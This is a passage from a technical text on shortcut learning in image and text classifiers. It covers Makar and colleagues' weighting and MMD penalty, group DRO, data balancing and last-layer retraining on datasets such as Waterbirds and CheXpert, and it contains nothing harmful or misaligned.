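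One of those assumptions is that the image always determines X* exactly. This would fail if the background sometimes hid the bird, and it can fail if the shortcut changes how the label shows up in the input. *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction* (Makar and D'Amour, 2022), a follow-up to the original work, gives the example of diagnosing a heart condition from an electrocardiogram, with the patient's age as V. The same condition looks very different in a child and in an adult, so the theory would need a different account of the best predictor. Makar and D'Amour consider pneumonia, with sex as V, a better fit because the two interact little in a chest X-ray.

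The method also requires overlap: both kinds of bird must occur on both backgrounds in the training data, so that 0 < P(Y = y | V = v) < 1 for every y and v. If the data contained no waterbirds on land, no weighting could make up for their absence.

Finally, the method is meant only for the family of distributions described earlier, in which P(V | Y) may change in any way but everything else stays the same. A hospital where pneumonia is twice as common is outside this family because P(Y) has changed. A hospital whose scanner produces different images is also outside it. Makar and D'Amour note that the theory could cover changes in P(Y) with a reweighted risk.

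### The unconfounded distribution

The family includes the unconfounded distribution P°, in which label and shortcut are independent, so P°(V | Y) = P(V). In the running example, half the birds of each kind would appear on each background. The researcher usually has no data from P°, but it defines what the network should learn. Makar and colleagues prove that the best predictor under P° uses X* alone and is also the optimal risk-invariant predictor for the whole family.

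In the training distribution, the image carries information about Y through both X* and the background, which correlates with Y. Under P° that correlation is gone, so once X* is known, the rest of the image adds no information about Y, and E[Y | X] = E[Y | X*]. A predictor can compute E[Y | X*] from the image because X* is a function of X.

Such a predictor is risk-invariant, as explained earlier. If another risk-invariant predictor had a lower risk in one of the distributions, it would have a lower risk in all of them, including P°. This is impossible because no predictor has a lower risk than E[Y | X*] under P°.

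This turns a problem about unknown future conditions into the ordinary one of finding the best predictor for a single known distribution. However, the resulting predictor is less accurate on the training distribution when the shortcut is the better cue there. In the earlier example, its accuracy is 80% instead of 90%.

### Weighting the training images

To estimate the risk under P° from the training data, Makar and colleagues weight each image by

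u(y, v) = P(y) · P(v) / P(y, v)

The numerator is the share that a combination of bird and background would have if the two were independent, and the denominator is its actual share. With 90% agreement, the weights are as follows.

| Combination | Share in training | Weight | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 45% | 0.25 / 0.45 ≈ 0.56 | 25% |
| Landbird on land | 45% | 0.56 | 25% |
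| Waterbird on land | 5% | 0.25 / 0.05 = 5 | 25% |
| Landbird on water | 5% | 5 | 25% |

The weighted loss is Σᵢ uᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ). It gives an unbiased estimate of the risk under P° because the average loss within each combination, R(y, v), is the same in every distribution of the family:

Σ P(y, v) · u(y, v) · R(y, v) = Σ P(y) · P(v) · R(y, v) = R°

In the example, a predictor that follows the background is wrong 10% of the time on the unweighted data, and one that follows shape is wrong 20% of the time. After weighting, the background predictor's error rises to 50%, while the shape predictor's stays at 20%.

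In principle, then, weighting is enough, but it makes the estimate depend on a few images. Out of 1,000, the 100 that break the pattern account for half the weighted loss. A standard measure of this effect is the effective sample size, (Σuᵢ)² / Σuᵢ², roughly the number of equally weighted images that would give an equally precise average. The average weight is 1 and the average squared weight is 0.9 × 0.56² + 0.1 × 5², or about 2.78, so the effective sample size is 1/2.78, or 36%, of the data. If both birds and both backgrounds are equally common and agree in a fraction p of cases, the effective sample size is 4p(1 − p) of the data.

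| Agreement | Weight if they agree | Weight if they disagree | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 80% | 0.63 | 2.5 | 64% |
| 90% | 0.56 | 5 | 36% |
| 95% | 0.53 | 10 | 19% |
| 99% | 0.51 | 50 | 4% |

Labelling errors make this worse. If annotators mislabel the bird in 1% of images, about 9 of the 900 agreeing images will look like disagreeing ones and receive the large weight. They will make up about 8% of the heavily weighted images.

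Another problem is that a large network can fit every training image, as Sagawa and colleagues' bird classifier did. Every loss is then close to zero, and multiplying it by 5 makes little difference, so the loss weights lose much of their influence late in training.

### Penalising what the features reveal about the shortcut

The penalty uses something the weighted loss leaves out. Under P°, X* is independent of V, so any predictor that uses X* alone must give predictions that are independent of V too. Makar and colleagues split the network into a representation φ and a final classifier h, and penalise the difference between the distribution of φ(X) on land backgrounds (V = 0) and on water backgrounds (V = 1). The full objective is

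minimise Σᵢ uᵢ ℓ(h(φ(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + α · MMD²(φ at V = 0, φ at V = 1)

where α sets the strength of the penalty. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the distance introduced earlier for comparing domains. Here it compares values of the shortcut instead, and it uses the same weights as the loss. Each pair of images i and j contributes uᵢuⱼk(φᵢ, φⱼ), where the similarity k is close to 1 for similar features and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Pairs with the same background count positively, and pairs with different backgrounds count negatively. Makar and colleagues say that other distances between distributions would also work.

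The weights matter as much in the penalty as in the loss. Suppose the representation is a single yes-or-no feature, and let k be 1 if two images have the same value and 0 otherwise. A perfect bird detector outputs "waterbird" for 90% of the images with water backgrounds and 10% of those with land backgrounds, because those are the actual proportions of waterbirds. Two water images then match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, as do two land images, while a water image and a land image match with probability 0.18. The unweighted MMD² is therefore 0.82 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.18 = 1.28. After weighting, the detector outputs "waterbird" for half the images on each background, so all three probabilities are 0.5 and the MMD² is 0.

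| Feature | Unweighted MMD² | Weighted MMD² |
|---|---|---|
| Bird only | 1.28 | 0 |
| Background only | 2 | 2 |

An unweighted penalty would therefore apply to the feature that the network should learn and lower accuracy, whereas the weighted one applies only to the background.

The penalty helps with both problems of weighting. In a small weighted sample, some backgrounds will go with some birds by chance, and the network can lower the weighted loss by using these matches. The penalty discourages this because it applies to any use of the background, even when the background seems helpful. It also depends on the features rather than the errors, so it doesn't disappear when the network fits every training image.

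### Choosing the settings

The objective requires choosing α and the bandwidth γ, which determines how quickly the similarity k falls with distance. Makar and colleagues tried values of 10³, 10⁵ and 10⁷ for α and 10, 100 and 1,000 for γ. Ordinary cross-validation, which picks the model with the lowest prediction error on held-out data, doesn't work well here because a network can overfit the penalty, so the MMD may be zero on the training images and large on new ones.

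Instead, they select a model in two steps. They first compute the weighted MMD on five separate parts of the validation data and discard any model whose average MMD differs significantly from zero in a t-test at the 5% level. They then choose the remaining model with the best predictive performance. Both steps use only data from the training distribution, which is an important advantage over the early experiments with IRM and REx on Colored MNIST, where researchers chose the settings on the test domain.

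But the t-test is a weak filter. With only five values, a model passes if its average MMD is less than about 1.24 times the standard deviation across the five parts. A model with a noisy MMD can therefore pass even if it still uses the shortcut.

### How far the loss can rise under a shift

Makar and colleagues want to know how much worse a trained predictor f can do in a new distribution P_t than its weighted training loss suggests. They split the difference into two parts:

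R_t(f) − R̂ᵤ(f) = [R_t(f) − R°(f)] + [R°(f) − R̂ᵤ(f)]

Here R̂ᵤ is the weighted loss on the training sample. The first bracket, the structural risk gap, is the change in risk when the correlation between label and shortcut moves away from zero. It would exist even with unlimited data. The second bracket, the learning gap, comes from having a finite sample.

For the structural gap, they prove that if the MMD under P° is at most τ, then

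R_t(f) ≤ R°(f) + 2τ

for every P_t in the family. Changing P(V | Y) only changes how much each combination of bird and background counts, so the gap depends on how much f's loss on each kind of bird differs between backgrounds. If those differences are small, no change in the correlation can do much harm.

The MMD has to limit the difference for each kind of bird separately, and this is where an extra condition comes in. Consider a predictor that leans on the background and has these error rates:

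| | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 10% | 30% |
| Landbirds | 30% | 10% |
| Average under P° | 20% | 20% |

The average error is the same on both backgrounds, so comparing averages would not reveal the problem. Yet if bird and background agreed in only 10% of cases, the error would rise from 20% to 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 30% = 28%. The theorem therefore requires the label to be representable, meaning some function of φ(X) gives Y exactly. The MMD can then count the landbirds' losses as negative when comparing the backgrounds, so the differences no longer cancel out. Makar and colleagues also assume that these loss functions belong to the class of functions over which the MMD takes its maximum.

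The theorem requires representability, which can't hold exactly if the shape indicates the right bird only 80% of the time, or if some labels are wrong. Makar and colleagues flipped 1% of the labels in their bird experiments, so strictly speaking the theorem doesn't apply there. The theorem is better read as an explanation of why a small MMD should help than as a guarantee for a particular trained network.

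### How much data the penalty saves

The learning gap is harder to analyse, and Makar and colleagues do so only for linear models, f(x) = σ(wᵀx), where σ turns the score wᵀx into a probability. Let Δ be the difference between the average image on land and the average image on water under P°. If the MMD is at most τ, the part of w that lies along Δ has length at most τ/‖Δ‖. This is because the average scores on the two backgrounds differ by |wᵀΔ|, and the bound on the MMD limits that difference to τ.

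The usual alternative is L2 regularisation, which limits the overall size of the weights, ‖w‖ ≤ A, and so shrinks useful and useless weights alike. *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) shows in a linear analysis that an L2 penalty reduces the influence of shortcuts and also of genuine causes that nobody has labelled. An L1 penalty, which favours models with few features, can even keep the shortcut and drop the cause if the two are perfectly correlated. The paper does not test the weighted MMD penalty, which avoids this problem in the linear case by targeting a direction that the auxiliary label identifies.

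To compare the two approaches, Makar and colleagues use Rademacher complexity, a measure of how closely the models in a class can fit random labels. The lower it is, the less room there is for overfitting. They split each input into a part along Δ, with length at most B⊥, and a remaining part, with length at most B∥. For n examples from P°, the upper bounds are

L2 alone: A · √(B∥² + B⊥²) / √n

L2 and MMD: (A · B∥ + τ · B⊥/‖Δ‖) / √n

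If A = 1, B∥ = 5 and B⊥ = 12, for example, the L2 bound is 13/√n. If the penalty reduces τ to zero, the other bound is 5/√n, so it takes only (5/13)², or about 15%, as many examples to reach the same bound. This reduction is largest when the background takes up most of the image and looks very different for the two values of V but consistent within each. Under P°, the penalty does not reduce accuracy, because the optimal risk-invariant predictor has an MMD of zero and so is not ruled out. The penalty should therefore help even if the training data contain no spurious correlation.

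If the data do contain one, the researcher needs the weights, and these increase the learning gap. The main term of the bound becomes

√(Λ · (κ + log(1/δ)) / n)

where the bound holds with probability 1 − δ, Λ is the average squared weight, and κ measures the complexity of the models. In the running example Λ is 2.78, the same number that gave the effective sample size of 36%. Weighting raises Λ and the penalty lowers κ, which is the theoretical reason for combining them. Makar and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds do not show weighting to be always worthwhile, since very large weights can outweigh its benefits. They assume that the weights are known exactly, although in practice researchers estimate them from the data.

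The result about P° and the bound on the structural gap also hold for neural networks, given their assumptions. Makar and colleagues prove the saving in data only for linear models, and their proof compares upper bounds on the errors, which need not reflect the actual errors. They also conjecture that the penalty doesn't raise the training loss much.

### The bird experiments

Makar and colleagues built their own version of the bird dataset, with gulls as the waterbirds and warblers as the landbirds. Many of the original background photographs were ambiguous, such as ponds that mostly reflected the surrounding trees, so they picked a few hundred clear ones and produced about 19,000 variants by rotating, zooming and changing the brightness. They fine-tuned ResNet-50, a standard image network pretrained on a large, general collection of photographs, and averaged the results over 20 simulations.

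They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a random waterbird a higher waterbird score than a random landbird. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. They tested each network on several sets of images that differed in how often the background matched the bird.

In one experiment the training data came from P°, so bird and background were independent. As the linear theory predicts, the networks with the MMD penalty still did better than those with L2 regularisation and those trained on randomly flipped and rotated images, both on data like the training set and under a shift. With the original, ambiguous backgrounds, no method was clearly best. This fits the theory too, since the two kinds of background then differ less from each other and each kind varies more. But it means that selecting clear backgrounds favoured the MMD penalty.

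In the other experiment, bird and background agreed in 90% of the training images. The full method did best, especially when the test distribution was far from the training distribution. Weighted loss with L2 regularisation did best among the methods without an MMD penalty. The full method largely kept its advantage with the ambiguous backgrounds, and when the researchers measured performance by logistic loss or Brier score, which also account for the confidence of predictions.

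Makar and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time. Weighting the training data made the biggest difference, and both versions that did so beat all those that didn't. With or without training weights, two-step cross-validation with weighted estimates beat ordinary cross-validation, though only slightly without them. A version that enforced the penalty strictly but used no weights in training or validation performed about equally poorly on all test distributions.

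Another version of the penalty compares the backgrounds separately for each kind of bird. In theory this version needs no weights, but it divides each training batch into smaller groups. If a batch has 16 images and only 10% are of one class, the comparison for that class uses about two images. With batches of that size, this version was far less accurate than the full method.

REx did so badly on the bird images that the researchers left it out of the main comparison. They attribute its poor performance partly to the lack of weights and partly to the need to split the data into four groups, one for each combination of bird and background. This result is little evidence of how well REx works for domain generalisation, where its inputs are domains with different correlations and the shortcut is unlabelled.

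### Pneumonia and the patient's sex

The second dataset was CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. The task was to detect pneumonia, with the patient's sex as the shortcut. Makar and colleagues adapted the experiment from *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2020), which found that a network could identify sex from these X-rays with an AUROC of 1.00. When Jabbour and colleagues made sex and pneumonia coincide perfectly in the training data, the AUROC for pneumonia on a test set without that correlation was 0.63, compared with 0.82 when the training data was also uncorrelated.

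Makar and colleagues ran five simulations and obtained these results under a shift:

| Method | AUROC for pneumonia |
|---|---|
| REx | 0.57 |
| Standard training | 0.62 |
| Weighting alone | 0.69 |
| Weighting, MMD penalty and two-step cross-validation | 0.75 |

Weighting accounts for 7 of the 13 points that separate the full method from standard training, and the penalty and its selection procedure account for the other 6. The full method still falls short of the 0.82 that Jabbour and colleagues achieved with uncorrelated data, but the comparison is rough because the two experiments differ.

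The size of the improvement is uncertain because the baseline was weak. Standard training reached an AUROC of only 0.71 even without a shift, which is low for a network that supposedly exploits a strong shortcut. If 90% of the patients with pneumonia are women and 90% of the healthy patients are men, sex alone gives an AUROC of 0.90. The networks may have been trained too briefly, since they went through the X-rays only 10 times. A better-trained baseline might have done better or worse under the shift, but it would have been a fairer comparison.

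The follow-up by Makar and D'Amour used the same code but trained for 50 passes. They selected 21,232 X-ray studies of patients with confirmed pneumonia or no findings. They sampled the training data so that 30% of patients had pneumonia and the 90% figures just given still applied. Men with pneumonia make up 3% of this data and get a weight of 6.6. A batch of 64 X-rays contains about two of them on average. Makar and D'Amour warn that such skewed groups can make the weights, and so the penalty, unstable.

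Makar and D'Amour tested the networks on six distributions, in which the agreement between sex and diagnosis ranged from 10% to 95%. This time standard training did best on data like the training set, but it deteriorated quickly as the correlation weakened and reversed, and the full method did better than it on the distributions furthest from training. The theory predicts this trade-off, so the follow-up is more convincing than the original X-ray result. But they trained only one network for each combination of method and settings, 30 in all. Their error bars come from resampling the test set, so they do not show how much the results would vary if the networks were trained again.

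Makar and colleagues caution that networks trained with their method still depend to some extent on features related to the shortcut. They recommend that people audit a model's output before using the model where the stakes are high, for instance to prevent discrimination by sex.

The evidence is also narrow. The bird photographs are composites, so the background cannot affect the bird's appearance, and the graph is correct by construction. The X-rays are real, but the researchers created the correlation by choosing which patients to include, so the shift was again the kind that the method assumes. Neither experiment tests the method in a different hospital, where the scanners, the patients and the frequency of disease may all change at once. The experiments show that the method can work when its assumptions hold, but not how often they hold.

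### Tests by other researchers

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compares several ways of removing a labelled shortcut on three datasets. The shortcut was stroke thickness in handwritten digits, sex in CheXpert X-rays used to detect fluid around the lungs, and an artificial filter in retinal scans used to detect deposits called drusen. Label and shortcut agreed in 95% of the training images and 5% of the test images. In this paper, rebalancing means showing the network the rare combinations of label and shortcut more often, which has the same aim as weighting.

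| Method | Digits | Chest X-rays | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Rebalancing and MMD | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| Rebalancing and distance correlation | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.98 |

On the X-rays, rebalancing alone raised the average AUROC over five training runs from 0.46 to 0.84. Adding the best penalty raised it by only another 0.01, well within the variation between runs. *MIMM-X* (2025) reports a similar result for two simultaneous shortcuts, sex and age. Both were correlated with the disease, and when those correlations were reversed, every comparison method except rebalancing fell to nearly 50%.

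The poor result for MMD on the X-rays is not evidence against Makar and colleagues' penalty, because Müller and Berens used MMD differently. They divided the network's features into one set for the disease and one for the shortcut, and used MMD to make the two sets have similar distributions. This does not make the sets independent, since two identical sets would have an MMD of zero. Distance correlation, which is zero only if two sets of features are independent, is closer to what Makar and colleagues intended.

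On the retinal scans, distance correlation improved on rebalancing by 0.08 AUROC, though the score for rebalancing alone varied by about as much between runs. Distance correlation also made the shortcut harder to recover from the disease features, which the AUROC does not measure. Müller and Berens tested this by training a simple classifier to guess the shortcut from those features. For the X-rays, it identified the patient's sex with 67% accuracy after rebalancing alone and 54% after rebalancing with distance correlation, where 50% is chance. For the digits, its accuracy on stroke thickness fell from 84% to 52%. A network's features can therefore still contain a shortcut that its predictions no longer rely on, and a new classifier trained on those features could use the shortcut again.

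## The case for standard training with balanced data

Rebalancing the data produced most of the improvement in Müller and Berens' tests. Some researchers go further and argue that ERM already learns the intended features alongside the shortcut, and that networks fail mainly because unbalanced training data lead the last layer to give the shortcut too much weight. If they are right, balanced data and good pretraining solve most of the problem, and special objectives add little.

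### Reading the bird from an ERM network

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) asked whether a network that relies on the background has also learned to recognise the bird. They trained ResNet-50 networks by ERM on several versions of Waterbirds, the set of edited bird photographs that Sagawa and colleagues created. They then tested each network on ordinary images and on images of the same birds against a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracies.

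| Training images | Tested on ordinary backgrounds | Tested on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches bird in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row never saw a waterbird on land, and it did worse than guessing on its worst group. With the background removed, it recognised birds almost as well as a network trained only on grey backgrounds. The network in the last row could not have learned a link between background and bird, but ordinary backgrounds still lowered its accuracy by 20 points. A low score therefore does not always mean that a network has learned a shortcut.

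These networks were pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so they may have been able to recognise birds from the start. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained small networks from scratch on images like those in Shah and colleagues' experiment. The digit in the top half was the shortcut, and the bottom half, which always determined the label, showed another digit, an item of clothing or a vehicle. To find out what a network had learned, they froze it and fitted a logistic regression to its features, using balanced data.

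When the shortcut agreed with the label in 95% or 99% of training images, the regression could predict the label almost as accurately as a network trained on the bottom half alone. When the shortcut always agreed with the label, the networks scored 0% on their worst group. The regression still predicted the label well for digits and clothing, but not for cars and trucks. ERM can therefore fail to learn an intended feature when that feature is much harder to learn than the shortcut and no training example separates the two.

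### Balancing the groups

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared special objectives with two simple ways of balancing the groups.

Subsampling keeps all of the smallest group and deletes random examples from the others until every group is the same size. In Waterbirds, this leaves 56 images per group, or 224 of the original 4,795. Reweighting keeps every image but draws from each group with equal probability. In 4,795 draws, each waterbird on land is drawn about 21 times, while each landbird on land has only about a one-in-three chance of being drawn at all. Both methods have the same aim as Makar and colleagues' weights u(y, v), except that equal groups also equalise the numbers of waterbirds and landbirds.

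Although subsampling discards 95% of the Waterbirds images, it did slightly better than reweighting on average over four benchmarks (78.8% and 78.4%). This is probably because a large network can memorise the few rare images, however often it sees them. If a linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly, unregularised training ends at the same boundary however the examples are weighted. Deleting examples can move the boundary, because some of them may have determined its position. When Idrissi and colleagues considered only models with weak regularisation and no early stopping, reweighting lost 12 points and subsampling lost 1.5.

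### Minimising the loss of the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) changes the objective instead of the data. The version that Sagawa and colleagues used minimises the average loss of whichever group has the highest:

minimise over θ: max over g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ), summing over the n_g examples in group g

The loss on any mixture of the groups is a weighted average of the group losses, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. A low value therefore protects against any change in the groups' proportions. The training algorithm keeps a weight q_g for each group and repeats three steps:

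1. Draw an example from a random group g and compute its loss ℓ.
2. Multiply q_g by exp(ηℓ), where η is a small constant, and rescale the weights to sum to 1.
3. Update the network with the gradient of ℓ multiplied by q_g.

Groups with high losses gain weight, so the network concentrates on them.

Like loss weights, the group DRO objective has little effect once a large network fits every training image, because the highest group loss is then as low as the average. Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO needs either a much stronger L2 penalty than usual (10,000 times the default, on Waterbirds) or early stopping, which ends training before the network fits every image. The table gives worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds.

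| Regularisation | ERM, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100% | 60.0% | 100% | 76.9% |
| Strong L2 penalty | 35.7% | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 7.1% | 6.7% | 74.2% | 86.0% |

A regularised network cannot fit every image, so the objective determines which errors it makes. Under ERM, the errors fall on the rare group because that group hardly affects the average loss. Group DRO prevents this, but small groups still generalise worse than large ones. To correct this, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where C is a constant and n_g is the number of training images in the group. This term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land. With the strong L2 penalty, adding it raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

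Sagawa and colleagues proved that for convex losses, such as those of linear models, there is always a set of fixed weights for which the group DRO solution is one of the minimisers of the weighted loss. For neural networks, such weights may not exist. In their counterexample, which has two data points, group DRO finds a compromise with a worst loss of 0.6, while every weighting leads to a solution with a worst loss of 1.0.

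### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues' method, deep feature reweighting, leaves the network's features alone:

1. Train the network by ERM on all the training data, without group labels.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Take a small held-out set with group labels and subsample it so that all groups are the same size.
4. Fit a logistic regression from the frozen features to the label, with an L1 penalty that drops irrelevant features.
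5. Repeat the last two steps ten times with different random subsamples, and average the weights.

The next table lists worst-group accuracies from Sagawa and colleagues (2019), Idrissi and colleagues (2021) and Kirichenko and colleagues (2022). The task in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, is to recognise blond hair, and gender is the shortcut. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.

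| Method | Year | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 2019 | 63.7% | 47.8% |
| ERM | 2021 | 85.5% | 79.7% |
| ERM | 2022 | 74.9% | 46.9% |
| Reweighting groups | 2019 | 88.0% | 83.3% |
| Reweighting groups | 2021 | 87.6% | 84.3% |
| Subsampling groups | 2021 | 89.1% | 85.6% |
| Group DRO | 2019 | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| Group DRO | 2021 | 87.1% | 86.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | 2022 | 92.9% | 88.3% |

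These figures are mainly of historical interest, since they all come from ResNet-50, but they show how much the apparent benefit of a special objective depends on the baseline. Group DRO's lead over ERM on Waterbirds fell from 28 points in 2019 to less than 2 in 2021, mostly because ERM improved. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and chose the settings and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on validation data.

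Group DRO had a clear lead on one dataset, MultiNLI. The task is to decide whether one sentence in a pair contradicts the other, follows from it or does neither, and words such as "never" are a shortcut for contradiction. Idrissi and colleagues measured 78.0% for group DRO, 69.6% for reweighting and 68.9% for subsampling. They suggest balancing is too drastic here. Only about 7% of the pairs contain such a word, yet subsampling discards 96% of the data. Last-layer retraining reached 74.7% in Kirichenko and colleagues' tests, closing part of the gap.

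### Is the fault in the last layer?

In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) retrained the last layer of networks that had learned their features in different ways. On Waterbirds, retraining raised the ERM network's worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 91.1%, while the group DRO network's went from 90.6% to 90.0%. Across six image and text datasets, no special method beat ERM by more than one or two points once both had a retrained last layer. Group DRO had therefore mainly improved how the features were weighted, which logistic regression can do with a fraction of the computation.

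Why does the last layer weight features badly? Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, trace part of the problem to the L2 penalty. If λₖ is the variance of the features along direction k, and vₖ measures how much that direction contributes to the output, the penalty is proportional to

Σₖ vₖ² / λₖ

A feature direction with 25 times the variance of another can make the same contribution with 1/25 of the weight penalty. If the background varies more than the bird in the network's features, the last layer will therefore be biased towards the background. Whitening rescales the features so that all directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Whitening before fitting the last layer raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 points without group labels. It made no significant difference on MultiNLI, where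 the shortcut may not be a high-variance feature.

Balance seems to matter more. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated reports that retraining helps even when the held-out set is as unbalanced as the training set. They varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the majority groups, separately in the training and held-out sets, keeping the amount of data fixed. Retraining generally beat ERM only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. Automatic feature reweighting, which seemed to work without balancing, gives more weight to examples that the ERM network gets wrong. Many of these come from the rare groups, so the method balances the data indirectly.

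Other results count against the claim that the last layer is the whole problem. Kirichenko and colleagues tested an ImageNet network on images whose shape and texture suggest different objects, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. The network followed shape in 21.4% of cases. Retraining only the last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert examined last-layer retraining on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023). They concluded that it can improve worst-group accuracy while leaving the model susceptible to spurious correlations.

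### What pretraining contributes

Much of the success on Waterbirds comes from pretraining. Izmailov and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, kept its features fixed, and trained only the last layer on balanced data. Its worst-group accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 92.9% when they also trained the features on Waterbirds. For a larger network pretrained on a bigger version of ImageNet, the figures were 94.0% and 94.3%. The bigger version includes many of the same bird species, so Waterbirds is a poor test of whether ERM can learn an intended feature from biased data. Training the features made more difference on the other datasets.

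Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, studied the same issue in five DomainBed datasets. Their networks started from a version of CLIP, which learns to give an image and its caption similar vectors. Before any further training, they scored each test image I with correct label text T, such as "a photo of a dog", by the cosine similarity of the two vectors:

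AlignmentScore(I, T) = f(I) · g(T) / (‖f(I)‖ ‖g(T)‖)

where f and g are CLIP's image and text encoders. They removed images that scored below 0.15, many of which had wrong labels, and those above 0.4, which often contained the label as written text. They then divided the rest at 0.21, the point where accuracy began to rise steeply. The score measures how well CLIP had learned to connect an image with its label, which is not the same as having seen similar images. Similarity to the nearest image in the pretraining data predicted accuracy much less well.

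| Method | Higher scores | Lower scores |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without further training | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| ERM | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CORAL | 70.6% | 45.8% |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Training that includes the test domain | 91.0% | 75.8% |

CORAL, which matches feature covariances across domains, did no better than ERM on either part. This fits the view that such objectives add little. But ERM did worse than CLIP without further training, so ordinary fine-tuning had damaged useful features. Good pretraining is therefore not enough if standard training overwrites part of what the network learned. CLIPood, which keeps the network close to its pretrained weights and outputs, beat ERM by 14 points on the higher-scoring images and 10 on the lower-scoring ones.

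The lower-scoring images are also inherently harder, as the last row of the table shows. But difficulty cannot explain the results for wildlife camera photographs. No method exceeded 25% on the lower-scoring images, while training that included the test domain reached 83%. The networks could learn the relevant features from suitable data, but did not learn them from the other domains.

### A task where imbalance helped

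*When Data Imbalance Helps* (Chou and Hoang, July 2026) challenges the advice to balance the data. Chou and Hoang trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, on lists of five whole numbers from 0 to 19. The label was whether the sum was odd or even. The shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even, and it agreed with the label in a fraction r of the 16,384 training examples. A run counted as a success if the network at some point classified all 2,048 test examples correctly. The shortcut gave the wrong answer on every test example.

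| Agreement in training (r) | Successful runs, one layer and one attention head | Successful runs, two layers and two attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| 70% | 2 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| 90% | 0 of 30 | 23 of 30 |

The smaller network behaved as the usual advice predicts, while the larger one never succeeded on balanced data and usually did at 90% agreement.

Chou and Hoang propose an explanation they call shortcut saturation. The network quickly learns the shortcut and classifies most examples correctly and confidently, so the gradients from those examples shrink towards zero. The minority examples remain misclassified and keep producing large gradients, which eventually push a large enough network to learn the sum. On balanced data the shortcut is useless, so neither group's gradients dominate.

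Chou and Hoang estimate that the average minority gradient should be at least r/(1 − r) times the average majority gradient, or 9 times at 90% agreement. The measured ratios were 8.8 in the smaller network and 16.8 in the larger one. A ratio of 9 is weaker evidence than it looks, because it arises whenever training stalls with the two groups' gradients pointing in opposite directions. The total gradients then cancel, so 0.9 times the majority average equals 0.1 times the minority average in size. The smaller network had almost exactly this ratio and kept relying on the shortcut. Any explanation of the larger network's success must therefore depend on what its second layer makes possible, and Chou and Hoang acknowledge that their evidence on this is correlational.

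The effect of imbalance also appeared when the shortcut was the first number instead of the largest, and when the label was the remainder after dividing the sum by three. In the three-way tasks, a shortcut that agreed with the label less often than chance also helped. The effect of depth was less consistent. In one of the three-way tasks, a one-layer network had the highest success rate.

All these tasks involve sums and remainders, which are hard for a network to learn even without a misleading shortcut. The larger network failed on balanced data because it did not learn the rule, not because it followed the shortcut. It succeeded in all ten runs on balanced data when the numbers ranged from 0 to 10, which makes the rule easier. Balancing has worked well on bird photographs, where the intended feature is easy to learn or already present from pretraining. Chou and Hoang's result shows that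 balanced data can be insufficient when the intended rule is hard to learn. They did not test subsampling, reweighting or group DRO, so the result is not evidence that these methods are harmful in practice.

### Where the group labels come in

Standard training with balanced data needs labels for the shortcut, as shortcut removal does. Group balancing and group DRO use these labels for every training example, as does Makar and colleagues' method. Last-layer retraining needs them only for a small held-out set. The strong ERM results from 2021 also relied on group labels in the validation data. When Idrissi and colleagues chose models by average validation accuracy instead, ERM's worst-group accuracy fell by 15.6 points on average over the four benchmarks, and the other methods lost between 10 and 24 points.

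Makar and colleagues' method of shortcut removal penalises features that reveal the background, while last-layer retraining keeps those features and gives them less weight. In one of Izmailov and colleagues' tests, a linear classifier could identify the background from an ERM network's features with a worst-group accuracy of 91.4%. However, last-layer retraining can relax the overlap condition. A network trained without any images of waterbirds on land may still have learned to recognise waterbirds, so the missing combination has to appear only in the small balanced set.

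## Do the training domains contain enough information to find the stable features?

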